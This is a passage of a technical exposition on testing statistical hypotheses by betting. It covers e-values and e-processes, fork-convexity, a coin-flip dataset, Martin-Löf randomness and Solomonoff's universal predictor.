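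This property is easy to check for A. Since *X** pays 1.5 on a 1 and 2/3 on a 0, the expected value of *X*/*X** under the rival equals the expected value of *X* when the chance of a 1 is 0.4 instead of 0.6. This is at most 1 because *X* is an e-variable for A. The logarithm of an expected value is never less than the expected value of the logarithm. The expected logarithm of *X*/*X** is therefore at most zero, which means that no permitted payoff grows faster than *X**.

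The distribution closest to the rival may lie outside the original set. Larsson and colleagues therefore look for it in a larger set, the effective null hypothesis, which contains every measure under which no permitted bet has an expected profit. Some of these measures have a total probability below 1. The best growth rate equals the smallest relative entropy between the rival and an element of this larger set.

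The theorem doesn't specify which rival Sceptic should choose. If the chance of a 1 is 0.48, A is false, but a Sceptic who bets on the rival 0.6 will lose money in the long run.

### Why mixtures escape refutation

Consider the hypothesis that a coin's chance of heads is either at most 1/4 or at least 3/4. A fair coin does not satisfy it, yet no bet on a single toss can exploit that. Suppose Sceptic's payoff is *a* on heads and *b* on tails. Because the hypothesis includes the chances 1/4 and 3/4, two conditions must hold:

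- *a*/4 + 3*b*/4 ≤ 1
- 3*a*/4 + *b*/4 ≤ 1

Averaging them gives *a*/2 + *b*/2 ≤ 1, so the payoff also has an expected value of at most 1 when the coin is fair. The same holds for any set, because adding mixtures to a set does not change any payoff's upper expectation. As Arnold and colleagues note, an e-variable for a set is also an e-variable for the set's convex hull, which consists of the original distributions and all their mixtures. Sceptic therefore cannot refute the set without refuting every mixture at the same level. Sceptic is even more restricted in this example, because the hypothesis allows a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails, so neither *a* nor *b* can exceed 1.

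Further tosses help only if the hypothesis connects them. If the coin has a constant chance and the tosses are independent, two tosses differ with probability at most 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8, compared with 1/2 for a fair coin. Sceptic can therefore buy, for 1, a payoff of 8/3 if the two tosses differ, and its expected value for a fair coin is 4/3. But if the chance can change from toss to toss while staying outside the gap between 1/4 and 3/4, every possible record has probability 1 under some member of the set, so no payoff can exceed 1 on any record, however long. No betting test can then produce evidence against the hypothesis, even though it excludes a fair toss on every round.

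Conversely, if the set contains finitely many distributions and the rival lies outside their convex hull, Sceptic can always find a profitable bet. The numeraire paper derives this from its general theory. *On the existence of powerful p-values and e-values for composite hypotheses* extends the necessary condition to sets of rivals.

That paper (2023) shows that if a single payoff is profitable under every rival distribution in a second set, the convex hulls of the two sets cannot overlap.

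Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, determine for arbitrary sets of distributions when a test exists that is more likely to reject the hypothesis under every rival than under any distribution in the hypothesis. A classical theorem, which Charles Kraft published in 1955 and credited to Lucien Le Cam, covers the case where all the distributions have densities relative to one common reference measure. In that case, such a test exists exactly when the convex hulls of the hypothesis and of the set of rivals are a positive distance apart in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

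The condition on densities always holds when the number of possible records is finite, as it is for any fixed number of rounds of A, B or C. These three sets are already closed and convex, so Sceptic has a profitable bet against each of them under a rival exactly when the rival lies outside the set. The distance also limits how accurate a test can be. On a single round, A and the rival hypothesis "the chance is at least 0.6" are 0.2 apart, so the two worst-case error rates of any test add up to at least 0.8, and Sceptic needs many rounds to tell the hypotheses apart.

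Closure matters because a rival can lie outside the hull and still be arbitrarily close to it. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the example of all Gaussians with variance 1 and a mean below 0. The Gaussian with mean 0 is not a mixture of these, but no permitted bet is profitable under it.

Without a common reference measure, the classical theorem can fail. Suppose the hypothesis is that a source always produces the same unspecified number between 0 and 1, and the rival is the uniform distribution. The rival is at the maximum distance, 1, from every mixture. Yet one observation is useless, because some member of the hypothesis gives probability 1 to whatever number appears. Two observations are enough for a perfect test, which rejects the hypothesis if the numbers differ, as they almost surely do under the uniform distribution. Larsson and colleagues restore the theorem for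 all cases by adding further limits to the convex hulls, some of which satisfy only a weaker version of the addition rule for probabilities.

### A test on 350,757 coin flips

A large set of real coin flips shows how much the choice between a complete and a partial hypothesis can matter. In 2007 Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery argued from physics that a flipped coin wobbles, spends slightly more time with its starting side up, and so lands on that side about 51% of the time. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, tested this prediction with 48 people, who filmed their flips of 44 types of coin. Each person flipped in runs of about 100, chose the first starting side at random, caught the coin by hand, and started each later flip from the side that had just landed up. The coins landed on their starting side in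 178,079 of 350,757 flips (50.77%) and landed heads in 50.01%.

The first hypothesis, a complete one, is that each flip has a chance of exactly 1/2 of landing on its starting side, whatever came before. A Sceptic who trusted the prediction would have bet on 0.51, multiplying the capital by 1.02 on each same-side landing and by 0.98 on each of the other 172,678 flips, and would have ended with about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ times the starting capital. Bartoš and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 1.76 × 10¹⁷, which corresponds to the final capital of a bettor who spread the stake over chances near 0.51.

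Take the partial hypothesis that the chance is between 0.50 and 0.51 on every flip. Sceptic can bet on a higher chance by paying 0.51 for each same-side ticket, or on a lower chance by paying 0.50 for each opposite-side ticket. The overall share of 50.77% lies inside the interval, so any constant bet on all the flips loses money. But the hypothesis covers every person's flips, and individual shares ranged from 48.8% to 60.1%, with ten people below 50% and fifteen above 51%. Suppose Sceptic had divided one unit equally among the 48 tossers and bet each part on a chance of 0.52.

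| Hypothesis about each flip | Sceptic's bet | Final capital |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.50 | 0.51 on all flips | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Exactly 0.50 | 0.51, leaving out the four tossers above 53% | 530,000 |
| Between 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.52 on all flips | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| Between 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.52 on each tosser separately | 333 |

The bets in the table differ in how far they count as evidence. Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery had published 0.51 long before the flips, whereas the separate bets on 0.52 were devised as an illustration with knowledge of the results. A bettor following that plan would have ended with a capital of 333. About 93% of it comes from one person, whose coin landed on its starting side in 1,682 of 2,800 flips. Without the four tossers whose coins did so more than 53% of the time, the rest of the stake would still have grown to about 21 units.

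Even a constant same-side chance for each person seems too simple. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that this chance began at about 51.5% on average and fell with practice, although they acknowledge that tiredness or loss of attention may have caused the fall. The tossers also knew which result Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery had predicted. An audit of the videos found nothing suspicious, and the researchers consider deliberate manipulation unlikely, but they recommend that a future study conceal its aim from the tossers.

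## Testing a partial hypothesis round after round

Hypotheses A, B and C restrict each round separately. After any history, each of them gives a set of permitted distributions for the next outcome, and any sequence of permitted choices is a member of the hypothesis. Other partial hypotheses restrict how the rounds relate to one another. Under the constant-chance hypothesis, for example, the tosses of a coin are independent, and the chance of a 1 can have any value but must be the same on every toss. Because of this difference, the obvious betting strategy works against A, B and C but fails completely against the constant-chance hypothesis.

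The obvious strategy is to choose an e-variable for the next outcome on every round and multiply the capital by its value. Suppose Sceptic does this against A and has a capital of *K* after some history. Under every member of A, the chance of a 1 on the next round is at most 0.4, so the expected capital after that round is at most *K*. The capital is therefore a test supermartingale under every member of A, that is, a test supermartingale for A. Arnold and colleagues base their test of a new option's advantage on such products of e-variables.

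Each bet against the constant-chance hypothesis must be acceptable for every chance *p* between 0 and 1. Values of *p* close to 1 rule out a payoff above 1 when the outcome is 1, and values close to 0 rule out a payoff above 1 when the outcome is 0, so the capital can never rise.

Waiting for more data doesn't help. After 500 ones and 500 zeros, nobody would seriously believe that the chance is 0.99, but the member with that chance still gives the record a positive probability. The next bet must therefore be acceptable at 0.99 as well. Even if the coin alternates perfectly between 0 and 1 for a million tosses, no test supermartingale for the set will have gained anything.

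### The smallest capital across many games

*Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by letting Sceptic play many games at once, one for each possible chance *p*. Sceptic starts each game with 1 unit of capital. The outcomes are the same in every game, but in each one Sceptic bets only against that game's value of *p*. Sceptic may report only the smallest capital across the games.

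Suppose Sceptic suspects that the coin will produce 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. In each game the best bet is the likelihood ratio, which is 1 divided by the probability of the record under *p* for as long as the pattern holds, and 0 once it breaks.

| Game against | After 2 tosses | After 10 tosses | After 20 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.1 or 0.9 | 11 | 169,000 | 29 billion |
| *p* = 0.3 or 0.7 | 4.8 | 2,450 | 6 million |
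| *p* = 0.5 | 4 | 1,024 | 1.05 million |

After an even number of tosses, Sceptic's capital is always smallest in the game against 0.5, where it is 2ᵗ after *t* tosses. Sceptic can therefore report a capital of more than a million after 20 tosses. This is legitimate because, if the hypothesis is true, one of the games is against the real chance, and Sceptic does not need to know which. Ville's inequality applies to the capital in that game, and the reported capital is never larger than that.

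The smallest capital is an e-process for the set. An e-process is a non-negative process whose expected value when Sceptic stops is at most 1 under every member of the set, whatever stopping rule Sceptic uses, provided that the rule relies only on what has happened so far. Every test supermartingale for a set is an e-process for it, but the alternating coin shows that the converse is false. If the first toss is a 0, the smallest capital is 1, in the game against *p* = 0. If the second toss is then a 1, the smallest capital rises to 4. For a fair coin this happens half the time, so the expected value after the second toss is 2. A test supermartingale's expected value could not rise from 1 to 2 in this way. The smallest capital's can, because Sceptic already had 2 units after the first toss in the game against the fair coin, and the smallest capital was below that.

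The same method tests whether a sequence is exchangeable, meaning that rearranging a record does not change its probability. By a theorem of de Finetti, the exchangeable distributions over infinite binary sequences are exactly the mixtures of constant-chance distributions. A payoff's expected value under a mixture cannot exceed its largest expected value under the distributions being mixed, so any e-process for the constant-chance hypothesis is also an e-process for exchangeability.

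A test is more useful if it does not depend on guessing one exact pattern. Ramdas and colleagues let Sceptic spread the stake over all rivals in which the chance of a 1 depends only on the previous toss. In each game, Sceptic's capital is then the average probability of the record under these rivals, divided by its probability under *p*. It is smallest where *p* equals the observed share of 1s. For a record of 100 tosses that has 51 zeros and 49 ones and begins and ends with a 0, their formula gives a smallest capital of about 6.6 × 10¹³ if the outcome switches only 10 times, and about 0.013 if it switches 50 times, as one would expect of a fair coin.

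If the long-run frequencies converge, this capital grows exponentially unless 1s are equally common after a 1 and after a 0. It eventually grows by about 45% per toss against the sticky source described at the start, which repeats its last outcome with probability 0.9. Ramdas and colleagues applied the test to 4,404 days of rainfall in North London, 59% of them wet, and rejected exchangeability at every level they tried.

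The test misses some departures from exchangeability. If the coin produces 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, half of the tosses after a 0 are 1s, and so are half of those after a 1, so the capital tends to zero although the pattern is regular. Sceptic can fix this by dividing the stake among rivals that use the previous toss, the previous two, the previous three and so on. Nothing can fix the case in which the first toss has a chance of 0.1 and all the others have 0.2. That sequence isn't exchangeable, but a single toss carries too little information to reveal it.

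Vovk solved the problem differently, by hiding some information from Sceptic. Sceptic sees only a p-value for how unusual each new outcome is among the outcomes so far, and useful martingales exist for a bettor with this restricted view. However, Sceptic must then decide when to stop from the p-values alone. With the smallest capital across many games, Sceptic can use all the available information to make that decision.

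Park, Hwang and Park (2026), in *A General Framework for E-process Stopping Rules in Best-Arm Identification*, use many simultaneous games to choose among options whose average rewards are unknown, such as competing treatments. They assign an e-process to each possible list of averages. The learner stops and chooses an option when the capital against every list in which another option is best exceeds 1/δ. If the choice is wrong, the learner has refuted the true list, which happens with probability at most δ.

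### Fork-convexity

A, B and C differ from the constant-chance hypothesis in being fork-convex. A set of distributions is fork-convex if it contains every distribution that can be built from two of its members, *P* and *Q*, in the following way. *P* generates the first *s* outcomes, and then a lottery, whose odds may depend on those outcomes, decides whether *P* or *Q* generates the rest, given what has happened so far. If *Q* gives the first *s* outcomes probability zero, *P* must continue, because *Q* provides no conditional probabilities for what follows. Ordinary convexity is the special case in which the lottery takes place before the first outcome.

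A is fork-convex because switching from one member to another midway never raises the chance of a 1 above 0.4, and the same reasoning applies to B and C. The constant-chance hypothesis is not fork-convex, because a coin whose chance of a 1 switches from 0.3 to 0.7 after ten tosses has no constant chance.

Ramdas and colleagues prove that a test supermartingale under both *P* and *Q* is also one under every distribution that switches between them. After the switch, the chances on each round are a weighted average of those of *P* and *Q*, and a bet with no expected gain under either has none under the average. A test supermartingale for a set of distributions is therefore also one for the set's fork-convex hull, which contains every distribution that repeated switching can produce. For the constant-chance hypothesis, this hull and its limits include every distribution over binary sequences,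 because one can switch to a coin with a new bias after every history. One of these distributions makes the observed record certain, so any gain on that record would be a sure profit under it, which a test supermartingale rules out. This explains more generally why the capital could not rise.

Conversely, they prove that if a set is fork-convex and meets a technical condition, which A, B and C all satisfy, then for every e-process there is a test supermartingale for the set that is always at least as large. Sceptic therefore loses nothing against A, B and C by playing a single game and betting one round at a time. Economists and operations researchers use a similar condition, called rectangularity, in models of decisions under uncertain probabilities.

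A small change to A destroys fork-convexity. Suppose the claim is only that the average of the chances so far never exceeds 0.4. One member has a chance of 0.4 on every round, and another has 0.1 on the first round and 0.7 on the second. Switching from the first to the second after one round gives 0.4 and then 0.7, which average 0.55 and so violate the hypothesis. Against this weaker hypothesis, no test supermartingale can exceed 2.5 × 1.25 = 3.125. From the third round on, a ticket on 1 costs its full value, because a 1 could be certain after two rounds with very small chances.

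Yet the constant bet against A with *k* = 5/6, which turned 1 unit into 3,325 after 60 ones in 100 rounds, is still an e-process. On a round where the chance of a 1 is *p*, it multiplies the capital by 1 + *k*(*p* − 0.4) on average. This factor is above 1 on some rounds, but the average of the factors over all the rounds so far is at most 1, and because they are positive, so is their product. So Sceptic's capital never exceeds that of a fair game against the member that governs the observations. This argument works only if *k* is constant. The bettor who won about 9,500 by betting only on every fifth round has no evidence against the weaker claim, which permits that pattern. *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes* (Ruf, Larsson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of this type for noisy measurements.

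### Ville's theorem for sets

Besides his inequality, Ville proved that, for a fair coin, an event has probability zero exactly when some betting strategy that starts with 1 unit and never goes into debt makes Sceptic's capital tend to infinity whenever the event happens. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that, similarly, an event has probability below a small positive ε exactly when some test martingale exceeds 1/ε whenever the event happens.

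Ruf and colleagues show that the theorem can fail for a partial hypothesis even when the event has probability zero under every member. In a simplified version of one of their examples, the hypothesis is that exactly one 1 will appear, at some fixed but unspecified time. The event "no 1 ever appears" has probability zero under every member. But however many 0s Sceptic has seen, some member puts the 1 later and gave those 0s probability one, so Sceptic's capital cannot exceed 1. The set of distributions in this hypothesis is not closed, because its limits include the distribution that always produces 0, under which the event is certain.

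The right condition involves alarms, which are rules for declaring, from the outcomes so far, that something has gone wrong. An alarm covers an event if it sounds at some finite time whenever the event happens, though it may also sound when the event does not happen. The alarm's error rate is the largest probability, under any member of the set, that it ever sounds. Ruf and colleagues define an event's inverse capital measure as the lowest error rate that alarms covering the event can achieve or approach. For a complete hypothesis, this measure equals the event's probability.

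They give a short proof that an event has inverse capital measure zero if and only if some e-process tends to infinity whenever the event happens.

1. If the measure is zero, Sceptic can choose alarms that all cover the event and have error rates of at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.
2. Let the capital be the number of alarms that have sounded so far. Its expected value is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 under every member, so it is an e-process.
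3. If the event happens, every alarm eventually sounds and the capital tends to infinity.
4. Conversely, suppose an e-process tends to infinity whenever the event happens. Then "the capital has reached *c*" is an alarm that covers the event, with an error rate of at most 1/*c*. Since *c* can be as large as one likes, the measure is zero.

For an event with measure 0.01, Sceptic can find e-processes whose values come as close as desired to 100 whenever the event happens, but none that guarantees more than 100.

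Under the constant-chance hypothesis, the event that the share of 1s never converges has measure zero. Some e-process therefore tends to infinity on every sequence in this event, although no test supermartingale for the set ever rises. The event is not evidence against A, because A does not require the share to converge.

Ruf and colleagues prove a similar law for independent measurements with a common distribution, but they need a shared limit on how much extreme values contribute to the average. Without one, the law can fail. Their example is a Cauchy distribution cut off at some unspecified size. Extreme values are so common in the full Cauchy distribution that averages never settle, but with a cut-off they converge with probability one. Until a measurement reaches the cut-off, though, nobody can tell that there is one, and Sceptic cannot profit even if the averages never converge.

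The theorem gives Cournot's principle a form that applies to partial hypotheses. Sceptic names an alarm in advance, and its sounding is the test event. Whichever member of the hypothesis is true, the alarm sounds with probability at most α, where α is very small, so under the principle it will not sound. The corresponding e-process equals 0 until the alarm sounds and 1/α afterwards. In *On E-Backtesting*, a study of how to check banks' forecasts of their losses, Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026) point out that any sequential test with a false-rejection rate of at most α can be turned into an e-process in this way.

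For a test event that happens by a definite time, such as five or more meetings in ten nights, the inverse capital measure is the event's largest probability under the hypothesis. The extra requirement of an alarm matters only for events that concern an endless sequence. This requirement seems reasonable for Cournot's principle, since an observer can reject a hypothesis only because of something that has already happened.

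## Sequences that no computable bettor can beat

Ville's theorem pairs each event of probability zero with a bettor who becomes infinitely rich whenever the event happens. Under the fair-coin hypothesis, every infinite sequence has probability zero. For any sequence, the bettor can stake everything on its next term in each round and double the capital every time. Every sequence therefore has a bettor who can beat it, just as a critic who chooses the test after seeing the outcome can reject any outcome. A useful definition of a sequence that passes every test has to restrict the bettors.

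### Von Mises's collectives

In 1919 von Mises proposed to base probability on infinite sequences that look like records of independent trials, which he called collectives. Bienvenu and Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, state his two axioms for sequences of 0s and 1s:

- The share of 1s converges to a limit.
- The share converges to the same limit in every infinite subsequence that a selection rule picks out. A selection rule decides whether to include a term by looking only at the terms before it.

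The second axiom excludes the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because the rule "take every second term" selects only 1s. Von Mises thought that experience supported the axiom, since thousands of gamblers had invented systems to beat the casino and all had failed in the long run.

If every rule is allowed, there are no collectives with a limit strictly between 0 and 1, because for any sequence some rule selects exactly the 1s. In the 1930s Abraham Wald proved that collectives exist for any countable list of rules. In 1940 Alonzo Church proposed a natural list, the rules that a computer program can carry out.

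### Ville's counterexample

Ville objected that the axioms allow sequences that no fair coin would produce. He proved that, for any countable list of selection rules, some sequence satisfies both axioms with limit 1/2 even though the 1s never outnumber the 0s in any initial segment.

*Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*, by Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein, gives a simple construction for a finite list of selection rules. Before writing each term, we check which rules would select it. The term is 0 if this exact combination of rules has come up an even number of times before, and 1 otherwise. The terms for each combination therefore alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0, so every 1 has its own earlier 0.

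Suppose the two rules are "take every term" and "take each term that follows a 1". The construction gives 01 followed by 0011 repeated forever. Half of the terms are 1s, and so are half of the terms that follow a 1. For an infinite list of rules, the construction has to bring them in gradually.

With a real coin, the lead switches between heads and tails. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the gap between them after *n* tosses repeatedly comes close to √(2*n* ln ln *n*), which is about 2,300 at a million tosses. For any ε > 0, Lieb and colleagues can keep the gap in their sequences below a constant times *n*^ε.

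Bienvenu and Shen describe how Sceptic can exploit any sequence in which the 0s never fall behind the 1s. If the lead of the 0s grows without limit, Sceptic bets the same small amount on 0 in every round. The capital never drops below its starting value and grows with the lead. Otherwise, some lead *d* recurs forever, and after some round *T* the lead never drops below *d*. Whenever the lead equals *d* after round *T*, the next term must be 0, so Sceptic stakes everything on 0 and doubles the capital. Sceptic doesn't know *d* and *T*, but can divide the initial unit among countably many bettors, one for each possible pair and one for the case of a growing lead. Sceptic becomes infinitely rich if any of these bettors does.

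A selection rule also amounts to a bettor who always stakes the same amount, may run up any debt, and wins only if the average gain per round does not tend to zero. Ville's bettors cannot borrow, but they win if their capital is unbounded, however slowly it grows. William Feller reviewed one of Ville's first papers and saw that the new bettors could exclude any set of probability zero, but he saw no reason to want this. A defender of von Mises can likewise say that the axioms were meant to describe only stable frequencies, but then they leave out our expectation that nobody should be able to grow rich without risk by betting on a fair coin.

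### Martin-Löf's tests

The Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf began working on random sequences while visiting Kolmogorov in Moscow in 1964–65. He found that no sequence meets one natural criterion for randomness, that the Kolmogorov complexity of its first *n* terms be within a constant of *n* for every *n*. We also cannot require a random sequence to have every property of probability one, because "is not this particular sequence" is such a property for each sequence. In 1966 he published a definition that uses only the tests a program can generate.

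*Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) defines a test of a hypothesis *μ* as a series of events *U*₁, *U*₂, *U*₃, …. For each *n*, a program generates a list of finite records, and *Uₙ* happens if the sequence begins with one of them. The probability of *Uₙ* under *μ* must be at most 2⁻ⁿ. A sequence fails the test if every *Uₙ* happens. For a fair coin, *Uₙ* could be the event that the terms in positions 3, 6, 9, …, 3*n* are all 0, so a sequence fails this test if every third term is 0.

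Each *Uₙ* is a test event in Cournot's sense, and the program specifies it before the first toss. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for *μ* if it passes every such test. Because there are only countably many programs, the set of sequences that fail at least one test has probability zero under *μ*. Martin-Löf also proved that there is a single universal test that all of these sequences fail.

### The Schnorr–Levin theorem

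In the early 1970s Claus-Peter Schnorr and Leonid Levin connected these tests with betting. Sceptic's capital is lower semicomputable if a program, given any history, can produce increasing lower bounds that converge to the capital after that history. The program need not indicate how close the bounds are. For a computable hypothesis, a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no lower-semicomputable test supermartingale is unbounded on it.

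Both directions have short proofs. If Sceptic's capital is unbounded on a sequence, let *Uₙ* be the event that the capital exceeds 2ⁿ. A program can recognise this event as soon as one of the lower bounds exceeds 2ⁿ, and the event has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ by Ville's inequality. These events form a test that the sequence fails.

Conversely, suppose a sequence fails some test. Sceptic starts by buying, for each *n*, a ticket that pays 1 unit if *Uₙ* happens. The fair price of this ticket is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the tickets together cost at most 1 unit. After any history, Sceptic's capital is the sum of the tickets' fair prices at that point. A program can approximate this sum from below as it generates the records that make up the events. On the failing sequence, every ticket eventually becomes worth 1 unit, so the capital tends to infinity.

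Schnorr thought this class of bettors was too large, since he saw no reason to approximate their capital from below but not from above. Requiring that a program be able to compute the capital to any desired precision leaves fewer bettors, and Schnorr proved that some sequences defeat all of them without being Martin-Löf random. His objection seems fair, because someone who knows only lower bounds on the capital may be unable to work out the next bet. The larger class has the advantage of containing a bettor who does at least as well as every other, up to a constant factor.

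### Solomonoff's mixture as a universal Sceptic

A likelihood ratio is always a permitted bet against a complete hypothesis. The converse is nearly true as well. Let *K*(*x*) be Sceptic's capital after a history *x*, and let *ν*(*x*) = *K*(*x*)*μ*(*x*). The requirement that *μ* expects no growth in the capital then becomes

*ν*(*x*) ≥ *ν*(*x*0) + *ν*(*x*1),

where *x*0 and *x*1 are the two ways to extend the history. If the two sides are always equal, *ν* is an ordinary distribution and Sceptic is betting on it as a rival to *μ*. If not, *ν* is a semimeasure, which can lose some probability from one round to the next. This corresponds to a bettor who throws money away.

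In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff was looking for a general method of predicting sequences. He proposed a weighted average of all computable hypotheses, with more weight on those that have shorter programs. No program can tell in general which programs define genuine distributions, so Levin later extended the average to all lower-semicomputable semimeasures *ν*₁, *ν*₂ and so on:

*M*(*x*) = *w*₁*ν*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*ν*₂(*x*) + …

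The weights are positive and add up to at most 1. Since *M*(*x*) is at least *wᵢνᵢ*(*x*) for every *i*, the ratio *M*(*x*)/*μ*(*x*) is at least *wᵢ* times the capital of the bettor who uses *νᵢ*. A Sceptic who uses *M* therefore has at least a fixed fraction of the capital of any other lower-semicomputable bettor. Hence a sequence is random for *μ* exactly when *M*/*μ* stays bounded along it. To test a different computable hypothesis, Sceptic keeps the same *M* and changes only the denominator.

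The ratio *M*/*μ* also compares *M* and *μ* as forecasters. A forecaster who gave the actual next term a probability *p* has a log-loss of log₂(1/*p*) bits on that round. Over a record, the losses add up to the logarithm of 1 divided by the record's probability, so log₂(*M*/*μ*) is the total loss of *μ* minus that of *M*. A sequence is random for *μ* exactly when this difference, the universal predictor's advantage, has a finite bound. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, call the upper limit of this advantage the sequence's randomness deficiency. By Ville's inequality, a sequence that *μ* generates has a deficiency above 20 bits with probability at most about one in a million.

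Suppose the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and the distribution that makes this certain has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in *M*. After *n* tosses, *M* gives the record a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the fair-coin hypothesis gives it 2⁻ⁿ. The universal Sceptic's capital is therefore at least 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰⁰, which exceeds a million by the 120th toss. With a different programming language, the weight might be 2⁻⁵⁰ or 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. This does not affect whether the capital is bounded, but it can affect whether a given finite record refutes the hypothesis at a given level. The universal Sceptic marks the limit of what betting can detect, but nobody can run it as a test, because no program can compute *M* exactly.

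### Random sequences that mislead the universal predictor

The mixture's forecast probability of outcome *a* after history *x* is the ratio *M*(*xa*)/*M*(*x*). Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a computable hypothesis *μ* governs the sequence, these forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. If *μ* has weight *w* in the mixture, the expected sum of the squared errors in the forecast probability of a 0 is at most ½ ln(1/*w*). For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ the bound is about 35, so the expected number of rounds with an error larger than 0.1 is at most about 3,500.

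*M*'s predictions need not converge on every random sequence, even though randomness can be defined in terms of *M* itself. A standard textbook contained an incorrect proof that they always do. Hutter and Muchnik constructed a counterexample for the fair coin.

1. Build a sequence *α* term by term. Make the *n*th term 0 if *M* would then give the first *n* terms a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and 1 otherwise. Either way *M* gives them at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the ratio of *M* to the fair-coin probability never exceeds 1 and *α* is random.
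2. Let *ν* spread probability as a fair coin does, but only over the sequences that come before *α* in dictionary order. A program can approximate *ν* from below, because better approximations to *M* can only move the computed version of *α* later in that order.
3. Whenever the next term of *α* is 0, writing a 1 instead would give a sequence that comes after *α*. So *ν* predicts the 0 with certainty.
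4. Mix *ν* and *M* with weights 8/9 and 1/9. The result is another universal predictor. Wherever *α* has a 0 followed by a 1, which is about a quarter of the time, this predictor gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3 instead of 1/2.

These confident and correct predictions don't make the capital grow without bound, because when the next term of *α* is 1, *ν* gives it a probability below 1/2, and the resulting losses offset the gains. The capital keeps swinging within a bounded range. Randomness requires only that the capital stay bounded, but the predictions converge only if the swings shrink to zero.

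Hutter and Muchnik also show that the predictions can converge on a sequence that is not random. If Sceptic's capital grows by a factor of 1 + 1/*n* in round *n*, it reaches *n* + 1 after *n* rounds, so it is unbounded. The factors approach 1, so the probabilities that *M* and *μ* give to the actual terms converge. A bettor can therefore gain unbounded capital against a hypothesis whose forecasts are nearly right in the long run.

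Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, proved that for every universal mixture, whatever its weights, there is a random sequence for the fair coin on which the predictions fail to converge. Saarinen's master's thesis extends some of these failures to any computable hypothesis whose forecasts all stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

One repair is Hutter and Muchnik's predictor *W*, which averages only over genuine distributions and semimeasures that are very close to being distributions until they stop predicting altogether. Its predictions converge to those of any computable hypothesis on every sequence that is random for that hypothesis. However, unlike the original mixture, *W* does not dominate all the other semimeasures, and its rate of convergence was still unknown when Lattimore and Hutter wrote.

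Another way to guarantee convergence is to require more randomness of the sequence. Lattimore and Hutter cite a proof by Kenshi Miyabe that every universal semimeasure converges on the "2-random" sequences, which also pass tests that can use an oracle for the halting problem (determining which programs eventually stop). The sequence *α* is not 2-random, because a program with such an oracle can compute it. It remained open whether some universal semimeasure that is not a mixture converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence. The sequences where convergence fails are consistent with Solomonoff's theorem, because any computable hypothesis gives them total probability zero.

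### Randomness for interval forecasts

De Cooman and De Bock extend the betting definition to forecasts that give an interval for the chance of a 1. A sequence is random for an interval forecast if no bettor in the chosen computable class becomes infinitely rich on it while making only bets acceptable for every chance in the interval. They build on *Computable Randomness is Inherently Imprecise* (2017), which combines Walley's theory of imprecise probabilities with Shafer and Vovk's games.

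Hypothesis A forecasts the interval from 0 to 0.4 on every round. Calling a sequence random for A means only that no permitted bettor refutes A on it. The sequence 0, 0, 0, ... is random for A, even though a very short program can print it. A sequence with a 1 in every fifth place and 0s elsewhere is not, because a computable bettor can exploit the pattern. More generally, if a computable rule selects infinitely many rounds of a sequence that is random for A, the share of 1s among them eventually stays below any given level above 0.4. This is von Mises's second axiom with an upper bound in place of an exact limit.

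If a sequence is random for one constant interval, it is also random for every wider one, because widening the interval leaves Sceptic fewer bets. Every sequence is random for the full interval from 0 to 1. De Cooman and De Bock show that there may be no narrowest interval for which a sequence is random, and that when there is one, it need not be a single number.

Independent tosses can produce both cases. Suppose the chance of a 1 is 0.3 on odd rounds and 0.5 on even rounds. Then, with probability one, the narrowest interval is 0.3 to 0.5. A claimed ceiling of 0.45, for example, fails against a bettor who buys tickets on 1 only on even rounds. Now suppose the chance is 0.5 + 0.4/√*n* on odd rounds and 0.5 − 0.4/√*n* on even rounds. Any interval that extends on both sides of 0.5 eventually contains all later chances, and Sceptic can gain only a finite amount before that. But the deviations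 shrink so slowly that Sceptic becomes infinitely rich against the exact forecast 0.5. There is therefore no narrowest interval that works, although the intervals that work can be as narrow as we like.

The two sequences need wide intervals only because the forecast has to be constant, and a precise forecast that changes from round to round would fit both. But some sequences fit no precise computable forecast, even a changing one. Suppose an adversary has a list of all computable rules that forecast a single number and devotes infinitely many rounds to each. On those rounds, the adversary computes the rule's forecast to two decimal places and sets the chance of a 1 to 0.3 or 0.5, whichever is farther away. Each rule is then wrong by roughly 0.1 or more infinitely often, and a bettor who knows the rule and its rounds can tell whether the forecast is too high or too low. With probability one,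 the resulting sequence is random for the interval from 0.3 to 0.5 but not for any precise computable forecast. This supports de Cooman and De Bock's conclusion that randomness is inherently imprecise.

De Cooman and De Bock also prove that the sequences that are random for a given constant interval form a "meagre" set, which is small in a topological sense, unless the interval runs from 0 to 1. The reason can be seen in A, where a long enough run of 1s after any finite record would take the capital of the bettor with *k* = 5/6 above any given level. They infer that the important contrast is between the full interval and all the others, rather than between precise and imprecise forecasts. But a meagre set can still be very probable, and the sequences that are random for A have probability one under every distribution in A.

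### Randomness for a class of distributions

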